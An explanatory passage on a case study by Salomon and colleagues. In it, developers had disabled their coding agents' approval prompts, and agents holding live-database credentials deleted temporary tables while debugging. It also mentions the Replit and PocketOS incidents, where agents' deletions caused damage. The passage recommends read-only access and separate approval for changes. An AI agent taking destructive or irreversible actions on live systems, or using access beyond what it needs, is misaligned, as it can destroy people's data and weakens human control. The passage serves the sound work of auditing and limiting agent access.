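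Records of real use describe three developers who had turned off their agents' approval requests because the interruptions slowed them down. The agents' environments also held credentials for live databases. While debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. The deletions were appropriate to the task and caused no harm, because both tables were temporary and the developers had created them for debugging.

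A count of harmful events would be zero for this team. But no control distinguished a temporary table from one that held customers' data, so a different task could have ended like the Replit and PocketOS deletions. The third agent had the same access, but the account includes no deletion by it, so even a log of every risky command might not have revealed the risk from that access.

Salomon and colleagues argue that a company should record this kind of access as a weakness in its own right, and keep the record open until someone removes the access, adds a safeguard or formally accepts the risk. They suggest giving these developers' agents read-only access to live databases, with temporary permission and a separate approval for any necessary change. Someone should then test every affected setup to confirm that an agent can no longer make such a change without approval.

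The case shows that an agent can have dangerous access without causing harm, but not how common this is. The records are confidential, and Salomon and colleagues don't present the case as a controlled study or an estimate of prevalence. A company can still check its own agents, including those that have never caused a problem, by listing the systems each one can change.
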